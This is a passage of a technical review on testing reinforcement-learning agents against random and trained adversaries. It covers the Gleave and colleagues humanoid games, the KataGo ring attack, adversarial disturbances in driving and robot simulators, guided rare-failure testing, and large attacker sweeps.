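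LEICA improved on MAPPO by an average of 17 points against familiar configurations and 25 points against new ones. Its agents use what they have seen so far in a battle to infer what kind of enemy they face. They also earn extra reward for actions likely to change what the enemy does next. For example, an agent that moves may cause a zealot to turn and chase it.

Most of LEICA's advantage over MAPPO came from the extra reward. With ten training configurations, a version of LEICA in which the researchers specified what the agents directly control won 57% of battles against new enemies. Without the extra reward, it won 28%, while MAPPO won 20%. Recognising the enemy therefore added about 8 percentage points, and learning how to influence it added about 28 more.

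LEICA's advantage depends partly on the enemies following fixed rules. They react to the agents but don't learn from them, so a way of luring a zealot keeps working as long as the enemy uses that script. Enemies that learn are outside the main scope of Kim and colleagues' study. Even against fixed scripts, LEICA lost about two-thirds of its battles with new enemies in the largest experiment.

### Random starts, random actions and varied strategies

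SMACv2's random starts stop a team from winning with a memorised sequence, but the enemy still follows predictable patterns, most of which random actions would remove. None of these studies used an enemy that picks every action at random, although some of Kim and colleagues' scripts choose targets or movements that way. A fully random enemy would probably be weak in StarCraft, because its units would spread their fire and wander out of position. Testing agents against it would show whether they depend on the default order, but training against it would give them little practice against coordinated attacks.

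Varied strategies also test whether agents can recognise an enemy's strategy and adapt to it. Suppose an enemy tosses a fair coin before each battle to decide whether to shoot at the nearest marine or the weakest throughout. At the start, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about its strategy. If its first shot hits a marine that is the nearest but not the weakest, that uncertainty falls to zero.

An enemy that tosses the coin only once is a better test of adaptation than one that tosses it again before every shot. If the enemy tossed before every shot, the agents could not use its earlier shots to predict the next one, so they could do no better than learn one compromise that suits both kinds of shot. That enemy would still be the better benchmark by the entropy argument that Purves and colleagues made, since each toss adds another bit and makes it harder to predict.

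Testing against a wide variety of scripts is not the same as searching for one team's weaknesses, but StarCraft researchers already have the software for such a search. *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022) adapted SMAC so that both sides can learn, and *SLICR* (2026) extended SMAC-HARD with enemy teams that were trained and then frozen. To train an adversary, a tester would instead freeze the team being tested and let the enemy learn against it.

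## Simulated wrestlers and footballers: safe against random opponents, beaten by trained ones

Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries to beat simulated robots that wrestle, race and take penalties. They also set the same robots against opponents that moved at random or not at all. One robot runner lost fewer than 1 in 100 games to a random opponent and 86 in 100 to a trained one.

### The games and the robots

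The games and their players came from OpenAI, where Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues had created them for *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017). Gleave and colleagues used four of the games:

- Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out between two humanoid robots. The kicker wins if the ball goes between the posts. Otherwise the goalkeeper wins, provided it has stayed close to the goal.
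- In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner and a humanoid blocker start face to face. The runner wins by reaching the finish line, and the blocker wins if the runner doesn't get there.
- In Sumo Humans, two humanoids meet in a round arena, and a player wins by staying up after the other has fallen.
- Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged robots.

A robot senses the positions, speeds and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints. The opponent can therefore change the robot's inputs by moving, without touching it.

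Bansal and colleagues had trained the robots by self-play for between 680 million and 1,360 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze 11 of these agents, which they called victims, and trained adversaries against each one for 20 million steps, at most 3% of the victim's training. An adversary received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw. It could play the victim any number of times but had no access to its network's internals. Training one adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores. Gleave and colleagues trained five per victim, from different random seeds, and kept the best.

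They then played 1,000 games between each victim and each of its opponents. The opponents included the adversary, ordinary players from OpenAI's collection, a player that took random actions and one that exerted no force.

### Winning from the floor

In You Shall Not Pass, the ordinary blocker won 47% of its games and the adversary won 86%. The adversary dropped to the ground and stayed there in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without any contact between them.

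The adversarial goalkeepers in Kick and Defend didn't get to their feet either. In slides about the work, Gleave and colleagues show one that won 93% of its games, compared with 80% for an ordinary goalkeeper.

This trick can't work in Sumo Humans, where a player that falls over loses at once. The adversaries there learned to kneel in a stable position in the centre of the arena. One victim fell over in 88% of its games while trying to tackle the kneeling adversary. Adversaries won 62% and 45% of their games against the other two victims, less often than the best ordinary opponents did.

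### Whether any strange opponent would do

A runner trained only against blockers that stand and block may never have faced one that writhes on the floor. If any unfamiliar opponent could make the runner fail, the adversary's training would have added little. Gleave and colleagues checked this by including random and lifeless players, which behave strangely but aren't trained to exploit the victim's weaknesses.

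Both players won less than 1% of their games in You Shall Not Pass and the two sumo games, but as many as 30% to 50% in Kick and Defend. Gleave and colleagues concluded that most victims could handle ordinary kinds of unfamiliarity, and that unfamiliarity alone could not explain the adversaries' success.

You Shall Not Pass provides the best evidence for this. The random blocker can't stay on its feet, and the trained one also ends up on the ground, which the rules don't penalise. Gleave and colleagues describe the trained adversary's behaviour as "seemingly random". But the runner got past the random blocker more than 99% of the time and past the trained one only 14% of the time. The particular way the trained adversary moved and lay must have made the difference.

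The sumo result is much weaker evidence. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* points out that a humanoid with a random policy cannot stand and loses within a few steps. The game ends before the victim faces much unfamiliar behavior, so almost any wrestler that can briefly stay upright would pass this test.

The 30% to 50% in Kick and Defend is also hard to interpret. A goalkeeper wins whenever the kicker fails to score, so even a lifeless one wins if the kicker trips or shoots wide. Some of these wins probably happen because the kickers are unreliable, not because they are reacting to a strange opponent. Games against a lifeless player are a useful control because they show roughly how often an agent fails unopposed.

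Gleave and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the activity inside the victims' networks during games against an ordinary opponent. They then used the model to calculate how likely the activity in other games was. Activity during games against the adversary was the least likely, but activity during games against the random player was only slightly more likely. By this measure, the random player was nearly as unfamiliar to the victims as the adversary, but it was harmless in You Shall Not Pass.

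A tester who used only random opponents would have judged the runner safe. More games would hardly have helped, because random movements seldom produce a long, exact sequence. Watching for dangerous-looking opponents wouldn't have helped either, because the adversaries don't look challenging to humans, as Gleave (2020) notes in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, a plain account of the study. He recommends testing safety-critical agents by training adversaries against them, since these victims did well on average against ordinary and random opponents but extremely badly in the worst case.

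### Hiding the blocker from the runner

If the adversary wins through what the runner sees, it should lose its advantage against a runner that can't see it. Gleave and colleagues tested this with a "masked" runner, replacing its readings of the blocker's position with fixed values typical of the start of a game. They changed nothing else about the runner and used the same adversary.

The masked runner, which had no information about the adversary's position, won 99% of its games against the adversary by running past it. The adversary had therefore not been winning by getting in the way.

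Masking is not a practical defence, because a runner needs to see a blocker that actually blocks. The ordinary blocker won 47% of the time against the normal runner and 78% against the masked one. In Pong, hiding the opponent's paddle ruined the play of agents that had been using it to find the ball. Here, hiding the opponent removed information that helped the runner against ordinary blockers but that an adversary could exploit.

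This would not happen to an ideal reasoner, which can't do worse on average with more information because it can ignore whatever doesn't help. The runner had learned responses that worked for the positions ordinary blockers take up, but its training had not corrected its responses to other positions.

The four policies also form a cycle:

- The adversary beats the normal runner (86%).
- The normal runner narrowly beats the ordinary blocker (53%).
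- The ordinary blocker beats the masked runner (78%).
- The masked runner beats the adversary (99%).

No single ranking of the policies can describe these results. Gleave and colleagues found this surprising, since professional footballers and sumo wrestlers reliably beat amateurs. It also matters for self-play, because self-play works best when a policy that beats the latest opponent is also better in general.

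### Training the runner against its adversary

An obvious remedy is to let the runner practise against the adversary that beats it. Gleave and colleagues gave two runners another 20 million steps of training each. One practised only against the adversary, while the other faced either the adversary or the ordinary blocker, picked at random before each game.

Both runners learned to counter the adversary, whose win rate fell from 86% to about 10%. But the runner that had practised only against the adversary lost its ability to play against the ordinary blocker. The runner with mixed practice kept most of that ability, although the ordinary blocker's win rate against it rose from 47% to 57%.

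Gleave and colleagues then froze the retrained runners and trained new adversaries against them. The new adversaries won at least as often as the original adversaries had before the runners were retrained. In the example in their slides, the retrained runner lost 11% of its games to the old adversary and 88% to the new one. The new adversary also won 76% of its games against the original runner, which it had not trained against.

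Testing against only the old adversary would have made the defence look like a success. Once the runner has trained against an adversary, a good score against it mostly shows that the runner has learned to beat that adversary. This is much easier than having no weaknesses that a new adversary could exploit.

The defence did change how the runner failed. The first adversary made it fall without touching it, whereas the new ones lay on the ground and tripped it. Gleave regards this as a meaningful improvement, because confusing the runner was no longer enough to make it fall. That seems fair as a description of the weakness, but the runner's measured worst case was no better than before. The study doesn't report whether the second attack needed more training than the first, which would be another way to tell whether the runner had become harder to beat.

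### Why a failed attack proves little

An agent's score against any one opponent σ, even a trained adversary, is only an upper bound on its worst-case score. It therefore puts a lower bound on the agent's exploitability:

exploitability(π) ≥ v* − J(π, σ).

The bound is easy to work out for sumo, where both players have the same task. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, perfect play on both sides earns each player an average of 0.5. The victim in question fell in 88% of its games against the kneeling adversary. If it lost all of those games, it averaged at most 0.12, so its exploitability is at least 0.38 and at most 0.5.

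In You Shall Not Pass, the two sides have different tasks and nobody knows the value of the game. If the runner and the ordinary blocker had both been playing perfectly, neither could have gained by changing its policy. The blocker's side gained 39 percentage points, so at least one of them was playing imperfectly. In principle the fault could lie entirely with the ordinary blocker, but the policy that replaced it doesn't seem to be good at blocking in general, since it loses 99% of its games to a runner that can't see it.

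The attack failed in Sumo Ants, where the adversaries won far less often than in Sumo Humans and did worse than ordinary opponents. Gleave and colleagues attributed this to the ants' simpler bodies. An adversary controls 24 of the numbers that a humanoid victim observes but only 15 of those that an ant observes, so an ant adversary has fewer ways to confuse its victim. This may be right, but the robots also differ in other ways, and one with four legs is harder to knock over than one with two.

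Later work gives a reason to doubt that the ants were safe. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) reran Gleave and colleagues' attack alongside two newer ones. The first, from *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021), trains the adversary to maximise the gap between its own reward and the victim's. The second, introduced in the 2022 paper, trains another network to imitate the victim, so that the adversary can act on a prediction of the victim's next move. The table shows how often each opponent won, or won or drew, over 1,000 games.

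| Game and result counted | Ordinary opponent | Gleave and colleagues' attack | Guo and colleagues' attack | Imitation attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend, wins | 28% | 48% | 80% | 89% |
| You Shall Not Pass, wins | 38% | 56% | 68% | 67% |
| Sumo Humans, wins | 7% | 22% | 36% | 72% |
| Sumo Humans, wins and draws | 7% | 61% | 77% | 87% |
| Sumo Ants, wins | 39% | 10% | 2% | 3% |
| Sumo Ants, wins and draws | 56% | 41% | 81% | 80% |

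The victims were the same in every column, so the differences in the results came from the attacks. A tester who had only the 2019 method would have put the kicker's failure rate at 48%, when the imitation attack made it fail 89% of the time.

In Sumo Ants, the ordinary opponent won 39% of its games and Gleave and colleagues' adversary won 10%. A best response would have won at least 39%, since it could have copied the ordinary opponent. The attack therefore missed a better policy, and its failure doesn't show whether the ants could withstand a stronger attack.

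The newer attacks won even fewer games but drew most of them. *Imitating Opponent to Win* explains that the victim can easily end a bout in a draw by jumping to the ground without touching its opponent. The ant won only about 20% of its games against the newer attacks, down from 44% against the ordinary opponent. Whether that makes the ant fragile depends on how much a draw is worth. If a draw counts as half a win, the ordinary opponent is still the most damaging of the four, averaging 47.5%, and neither newer attack gets above 41.5%. A tester needs to decide the value of a draw before the attack begins, because the adversary will pursue whatever result its reward favours.

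The same attack method can give very different results. In *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) reran the original attack on You Shall Not Pass, and the adversary won 59.6% of games, compared with the 86% that Gleave and colleagues had reported. Gleave and colleagues kept the best of five adversaries, which may explain part of the difference. When Zheng and colleagues gave the adversary an extra reward for trying behaviour unlike its earlier attempts, it won 83.9%. In their rerun, the original method produced a blocker that collapsed and failed to stop the runner, but with the extra reward the blocker learned to intercept it. Training many adversaries with different settings against each agent reduces this dependence on luck, but it takes a lot of computation.

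### Training against a population

Gleave and colleagues suspected that self-play had left their victims vulnerable because each one trained against opponents that were too similar. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested a remedy that trains one agent against many separate opponents, which differ only in their random starting weights. Training alternates between updating all the opponents while the agent is frozen and updating the agent while the opponents are frozen.

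Czempin and Gleave compared this with self-play in two small games. They trained five agents with each method for 25 million steps, then attacked each agent with three new adversaries that could train for up to 50 million steps.

In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam of light. Adversaries needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outscore agents trained by self-play, and almost twice as many to outscore agents that had trained with 80 opponents. But every opponent trained for as long as the agent did, so this defence took 81 times as many training steps in all, and going from 20 opponents to 80 helped less than going from self-play to 20.

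The ranking also changed as the adversaries trained for longer. They eventually outscored the population-trained agents on average, but their average score against the self-play agents fell after about 20 million steps. The self-play agents were frozen, so the adversaries attacking them must have got worse, which Czempin and Gleave attribute to unstable training. A tester can avoid being misled by saving copies of the adversary during training and reporting the most successful one.

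The other game, Simple Push, has two landmarks, and only the defender knows which one is the real target. The attacker, called the aggressor, tries to get close to the target and keep the defender away from it. It has to infer the target from the defender's movements, so the defender can mislead it. Against an aggressor from self-play, an adversary in the defender's role earned almost twice as much as an ordinary defender. Against aggressors from population training, an adversary with as much training as its victim did about as well as an ordinary defender. Training against two opponents was enough, and Czempin and Gleave found no clear benefit from using 4, 8 or 16. They suggest that the game offers only a few broad strategies, which a small population can cover.

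Simple Push also offers some support for the explanation of the ants' resistance. At first Czempin and Gleave could not find a successful adversary in this game. They then let the players send each other messages that a perfect player would ignore, because they had no effect on the rules or the score. Attacks succeeded with 50 or more possible messages and failed with 10. This is a cleaner test than swapping humanoids for ants, because the players' bodies stayed the same and only the number of inputs under the adversary's control changed.

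Both games are tiny, and Czempin and Gleave used only the original attack. They acknowledge that a stronger attack might beat the population-trained agents too.

### A superhuman Go program

The robots in these games play worse than people would, so their weaknesses might disappear in more capable agents. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for Go, a board game in which players take turns placing stones and capture groups that they surround. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and it plays better with more search steps, or "visits", per move. The first adversary got KataGo without search to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. After Wang and colleagues blocked that method, a new adversary learned to draw KataGo into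 forming a large ring of stones and then capture it. This adversary won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, enough to play far better than the best humans, and 72% when KataGo used ten million. Both adversaries lose to human amateurs. Expert players have learned the ring attack and can beat several superhuman programs with it.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new adversaries against three defences. The first defence was to add positions from the ring attack to KataGo's self-play, which its developer had been doing since December 2022. The resulting versions defended well against the original adversary, but a new adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits. Another won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, using a different attack in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit.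 For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training the adversary and training KataGo for nine rounds. The last adversary won 42% of games against the last KataGo at 65,536 visits. A separately trained adversary won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence made some attacks harder. The third defence used a different type of neural network, in case the original design caused the weakness. An adversary won 78% of games against the new program at 65,536 visits.

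These results are for KataGo as of May 2024, not the versions released since. As with the retrained runner, resistance to a known adversary did not carry over to a new one, even when the new attack was a variation that people find no harder to answer. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might still work, because KataGo learned to resist each fixed attack with fairly little computing. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries to find the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to beat them.

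## Driving and control simulators: random disturbances, trained disturbances and rare failures

The humanoids and Go programs lost to opponents in the same game. Many driving and control simulators have no second player, and the adversary is a disturbance, such as a push on a robot's foot, a change to the commands that reach its motors or a brief takeover of the steering. Researchers can set exactly the same limits on a random disturbance and a trained one, so comparing the two shows fairly directly how much a random test misses.

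### Well-aimed pushes

Pinto and colleagues brought the trained disturbance into deep reinforcement learning in 2017, building on a method that Morimoto and Doya published in 2005. They reasoned that an error in a simulator acts like an extra force. If a real floor has more friction than the simulated one, for example, the robot moves as if something were pushing against it. They trained an adversary to apply the forces that most reduced the agent's reward. They updated the agent and the adversary in turn, keeping one frozen while the other trained.

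In one of their tasks, a cart must keep a pole balanced upright. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the trained adversary pushed in the direction of travel. The cart could then save the pole only by speeding up further, which risked taking it out of bounds. A push the other way would have done less harm, because the cart could have slowed down to compensate. A random adversary would find the more damaging push only by chance.

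In one test, Pinto and colleagues froze each trained agent and trained a new adversary against it. Agents that had trained with an adversary did better than those that had trained without one. Results like this depend on how hard the adversary is allowed to push, since a strong enough adversary can stop any agent from succeeding.

### One action after every ten

*Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Seita and colleagues, 2019) compared random and trained disturbances in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The agent sees images of the track and has nine actions, which combine steering left, right or straight ahead with accelerating, coasting or braking. After every ten actions by the agent, the adversary takes full control of the car for one action. It either picks that action at random or follows a policy trained to reduce the agent's reward.

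The study compared six agents. The simplest used DQN. The other five used an ensemble, which makes ten estimates of each action's value instead of one. Wide disagreement among the ten suggests that an action is risky. Two "risk-averse" agents gave such actions lower scores. Four agents trained with disturbances, either random or from a trained adversary. These disturbances began only after 550,000 steps, because an agent that faced an adversary from the start never earned any reward.

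A car that crashes or gets stuck receives a "catastrophe reward" of −2.5. The table gives the average per episode, so figures closer to zero are better.

| Agent | Disturbance in training | No disturbance | Random disturbance | Trained disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | None | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Ensemble | None | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Ensemble | Random | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Ensemble, risk-averse | Random | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
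| Ensemble | Trained | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Ensemble, risk-averse | Trained | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The six agents rank in the same order under random and trained disturbances, except for second and third place. Under random disturbances, the risk-averse agent that trained with random disturbances comes second and the ordinary ensemble that trained with an adversary comes third. Under trained disturbances, the two swap places. Either test would have been enough to pick the best of the six or to reject the worst.

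The random test was a much poorer guide than the trained test to how badly an agent would do. One agent averaged −0.4 under random disturbance, or about one penalty every six episodes, but −2.0 under trained disturbance, or four penalties every five episodes. The best agent scored −0.1 in both tests.

Pan and colleagues explain that forcing a crash takes many deliberate actions in one direction. A random action steers right about one time in three, so five random disturbances in a row would all steer right only about one time in 243. The agent also has ten actions between disturbances to straighten the car.

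The rankings may agree partly because the agents differed so widely that almost any reasonable test would have separated most of them. Pan and colleagues don't specify whether they trained a separate adversary against each agent for the test. An adversary trained against only one agent might have missed weaknesses in the others.

Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023) did train new adversaries against each agent in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, and their rankings under noise and under trained adversaries agree less well. They used simulations of the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Half-Cheetah and Walker2d robots. They tested each agent with random noise added to its actions, then with the most damaging of the adversaries trained against it, using ten random seeds. The table gives returns on a normalised scale, with the noise result first in each cell.

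| Adversaries in training | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71, 0.42 | 0.59, 0.16 | 0.78, 0.36 |
| One | 0.74, 0.54 | 0.76, 0.19 | 0.80, 0.34 |
| Several, all counted equally | 0.80, 0.70 | 0.67, 0.24 | 0.36, 0.34 |
| Several, only the worst few counted | 0.91, 0.84 | 0.76, 0.52 | 0.83, 0.68 |

On Hopper, the two tests ranked the agents in the same order. On Half-Cheetah, the agent trained with one adversary tied for first under random noise, but the agent it tied with scored almost three times as much against the worst adversary. On Walker2d, one agent scored less than half as much as the other three under random noise, but about as much as two of them against the worst adversary. Many of these results varied widely between runs, so the small differences mean little, but on Half-Cheetah the random test clearly missed a large difference.

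### When a trained adversary becomes predictable

An agent that trains with an adversary may learn that adversary's habits, as the Pong agents learned the script's. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) tested for this by swapping adversaries between training runs that differed only in their random seeds. The adversaries added commands to the agent's own, up to a quarter of the largest command the agent could give.

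Each agent scored well against the adversary it had trained with and very badly against an adversary from any other run. A researcher who looked only at the final training score would have thought these agents were robust. The adversaries from other runs were not allowed to do anything more, but they pushed in ways the agent had not learned to counter.

Vinitsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that is learning to walk east while an adversary controls the wind. If the wind at a given spot always comes from the north, the robot can learn to lean north there. It will then do badly if the wind drops, and worse if the wind comes from the south. The robot also won't learn to walk safely if the wind changes direction at random at every step, because the gusts roughly cancel out and it can learn to ignore them. It needs to prepare for a steady wind from a direction it can't know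 in advance. The random gusts are less predictable than this steady wind by the entropy measure, but they are easier to withstand.

Vinitsky and colleagues trained each agent against three adversaries, picking one at random for each episode. An agent that leaned north to counter one adversary would be vulnerable to another. The agents' scores generally did not fall when they faced adversaries from other training runs.

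The swap alone can't rule out that adversaries trained three at a time were weaker. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore also changed the friction of different parts of the robots' bodies. On Hopper, agents scored an average of 472 after training with no adversary, 913 with one, 1,598 with three and 1,565 with five. Adding more than three brought no further benefit, possibly because the total amount of training stayed the same, so each adversary got less of it. The gains were much smaller on Half-Cheetah and on Ant, a four-legged robot.

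The swap takes little extra work for anyone who has already trained several agents with adversaries. It can show that an agent depends on its training adversary, but an agent that passes still needs testing against newly trained adversaries, as the retrained humanoid runner did.

Vinitsky and colleagues also trained agents with random mass and friction in place of an adversary. This worked well on Hopper and Ant but badly on Half-Cheetah. There, the agents averaged 3,864 across the same range of conditions they had trained on, while agents trained with no variation averaged 5,659. The agents with varied training had become good at low friction at the expense of their performance in other conditions. Vinitsky and colleagues suspected this was because training rewarded average performance. That can't be the whole explanation, since the agents' average was itself poor, and the researchers acknowledge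 that the training process probably also had trouble finding a good policy. With a different range of friction, the same method produced the most robust agents.

Training with an adversary is often unstable too. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *UACER* that the agent has to keep adjusting to an adversary that is also changing, and may never settle on a good policy. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) proposes a remedy for adversaries that learn faster than the agent and become too aggressive. It scores disturbances by the harm they do relative to their size, measured as the agent's total cost divided by the total squared strength of the disturbance. Doubling the strength of every disturbance quadruples the denominator, so the adversary's score rises only if the agent's total cost more than quadruples.

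### Searching for rare failures

Some of Pan and colleagues' agents crashed so often that a short test would reveal it. A well-trained agent may fail only once in 100,000 episodes, which is too rare for most tests to detect but could still be unacceptable in a car. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) introduces a way to find such failures with far fewer trials.

They tested agents on two tasks. In one, the agent drove in TORCS on randomly generated tracks, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure. In the other, it controlled a humanoid that had to stay standing after starting in a random posture. The tester could choose the track or the posture but could not interfere once the episode began. The tester therefore searched for dangerous starting conditions, all of which could also occur in ordinary random testing.

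A program could learn to recognise dangerous starts from examples of failures, but the finished humanoid agent typically fell only once in 110,000 episodes. Collecting enough falls to learn from would have taken longer than training the agent. Uesato and colleagues solved this by using the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the same agent, which had fallen far more often. Their method has four steps:

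1. During training, record the starting conditions of each episode, how far training has progressed and whether the agent fails.
2. Train a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training.
3. To test the finished agent, draw a batch of random starting conditions and run the agent only on the one with the highest predicted probability of failure.
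4. Repeat with a new batch until the agent fails.

The predicted probabilities are all likely to be too high when they come mostly from weaker agents. If every prediction is ten times too high, the network still ranks the starting conditions in the same order, so the tester runs the same episodes.

Uesato and colleagues applied the method to five agents for each task. The table shows the average number of episodes needed to find one failure for the median agent, with the range across all five in brackets.

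| Task | Random testing | Guided testing |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 5 (3–11) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 33 (19–56) |

For the median humanoid agent, random testing took 77 hours to find a fall, while guided testing took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Uesato and colleagues also reran the starting postures that had made the agents fail during training. This method took about 10,000 episodes to find a fall for the median agent. It found no falls for one of the five agents, which had learned to handle those postures but still fell from others.

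Finding one failure doesn't reveal how often failures happen, because guided testing deliberately runs the agent on difficult starts. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by giving less weight to failures from starts that the test over-represents. Suppose that 1% of postures are difficult, that the agent falls from those one time in 100, and that it never falls from the rest. The true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. A guided test that chooses difficult postures half the time uses them 50 times too often, so each fall should count as one-fiftieth of a fall. In 1,000 episodes, the tester would expect about 500 difficult starts and 5 falls, which gives an estimate of

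(5 × 1/50) / 1,000 = 1 in 10,000.

A random test of the same length would have about a 90% chance of recording no falls. Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 guided episodes, or 510,000 random ones, to be 95% sure of estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three.

Random testing was also a poor way to choose between agents. When Uesato and colleagues used it to compare 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different stages of training, 36 never fell, so the test could not rank those 36. Guided testing soon found failures in the weaker versions and led to the choice of an agent more than three times as reliable.

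The method depends on the finished agent failing in much the same situations as its earlier versions. If training removes the old weaknesses but introduces a new one, the predictor may steer the tests away from the new weakness. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at worst doubles the number of trials.

### What a clean record proves

If an agent fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

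(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3. After 100 trials without a failure, the bound is about 3%, and after 1,000 it is about 0.3%.

Measuring a very low failure rate takes a very long test. Uesato and colleagues imagine a company that thinks one accident caused by its self-driving car would outweigh the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. To show with 95% confidence that the car causes fewer than one accident per 100 million miles, the company would need about 300 million miles without one, treating each mile as an independent trial. The humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, so a tester would need about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more than the number used to train the agent (fewer than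 300,000).

The bound applies only to the random distribution the tester sampled. The humanoid agent would have a 91% chance of completing 10,000 random episodes without falling. If it did, the tester would report a failure rate below 3 in 10,000, which would be correct, since the true rate is about 1 in 110,000. But guided testing would make the same agent fall after about 33 episodes.

An adversary that acts throughout an episode can depart even further from random behaviour. Suppose it intervenes ten times, with nine possible actions each time, as in Pan and colleagues' driving task. A random adversary produces any given sequence of ten actions once in 9¹⁰ attempts, or about 3.5 billion. A deliberate adversary can produce it every time, so its success rate could be up to 3.5 billion times the random adversary's, subject to a maximum of 100%. To rule out even a deliberate adversary that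 always causes a failure, a tester using this argument would need more than 10 billion random episodes without a failure. For disturbances that can take any value within a range, such as the force of a push, a clean record under random testing gives no bound on a deliberate adversary's success rate.

### Training 2,328 attackers against each agent

A tester who is worried about deliberate attacks therefore has to search for them, and the result depends on how good the search is. In September 2026, Andam and colleagues published the most thorough version of such a test among the studies discussed here. Each agent faced three kinds of attacker, all of which distort its observations within fixed limits:

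- **PA-AD (1,296 attackers).** The attacker learns which harmful action to aim for. A separate calculation then finds a false observation that pushes the agent towards that action.
- **SA-RL (600 attackers).** The attacker learns to produce false observations directly.
- **Robust Sarsa (432 attackers).** A network learns to estimate the value of the agent's actions, and the attack uses these estimates to choose its false observations.

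The numbers are large because Andam and colleagues varied the settings that control how an attacker learns. For PA-AD, they tried six learning rates for the attacker's policy, six for its estimates of future reward, two network designs, three levels of encouragement to explore and two limits on the size of each update. They trained attackers with all 432 combinations (6 × 6 × 2 × 3 × 2), using three random seeds for each.

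To find out whether fewer combinations of settings would be enough, they trained PA-AD attackers with all 432 against six kinds of agent. For each kind, they listed the 5% of combinations that did the most damage, about 22. They compared the lists using Jaccard similarity, the number of combinations on both lists divided by the number on either. The similarities were low, so the most damaging combinations for one kind of agent were seldom the most damaging for another.

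This is probably because each frozen agent gives its attacker a different learning problem, so a learning rate that suits one may be too slow or unstable for another. If someone tests a new defence with attack settings that worked against an older agent, the attack may fail because its learning rate is wrong, and the new agent will look robust.

Testing with only one kind of attack can be just as misleading. The table shows results for three kinds of agent on Walker2d. For each kind of attack, it gives each agent's return against the most damaging attacker.

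| Agent | No attack | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 6,129 | 803 | 401 | 591 |
| PA-ATLA | 5,781 | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 |
| Advis | 4,627 | 3,190 | 2,155 | 3,620 |

Testing with SA-RL alone would suggest that PA-ATLA is more than twice as robust as Advis, the method Andam and colleagues propose, while testing with Robust Sarsa would suggest that Advis is more robust. On the worst figure in each row, Advis scores higher, with 2,155 against 1,624, though returns varied widely between episodes and agents.

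Attacking agents from all six training methods took about 8,300 processor-hours for each simulated robot. Andam and colleagues also tried choosing settings for Robust Sarsa at random instead of testing every combination. Trials with up to 56 random settings never found a stronger attack than the full search, but they came closer as the number of settings grew. A smaller random search may therefore be a reasonable compromise for testers with less computing power.

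### Averages, worst cases and the worst few per cent

A tester can combine results from hundreds of attackers into one score in several ways. In the invented example below, three agents each face 100 attackers. Agent A earns 5,000 against 97 of them and nothing against the other three. Agent B always earns 4,000, and agent C always earns 1,000.

| Agent | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean of worst 5% | Mean of worst 20% |
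|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,850 | 5,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 4,250 |
| B | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| C | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Agent A has the better mean and median, even though three attackers can make it fail completely. Andam and colleagues found this pattern in real agents. Averages are especially misleading for trained attackers, because many fail only due to bad settings. Every such failure raises the agent's average, so a tester could make an agent look more robust by adding weak attackers. Someone who wanted the agent to fail would use only the best attacker.

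The minimum correctly ranks B above A, but it also ranks C above A, although A earns five times as much as C against 97 of the 100 attackers. Ranking C above A might be right if a single failure could kill someone, but it would be strange if failure meant that a warehouse robot dropped a box, or if the three harmful disturbances hardly ever occurred in practice. The minimum also tends to fall as the number of attackers grows, so comparing two agents by their minimums is fair only if they have faced equally thorough searches.

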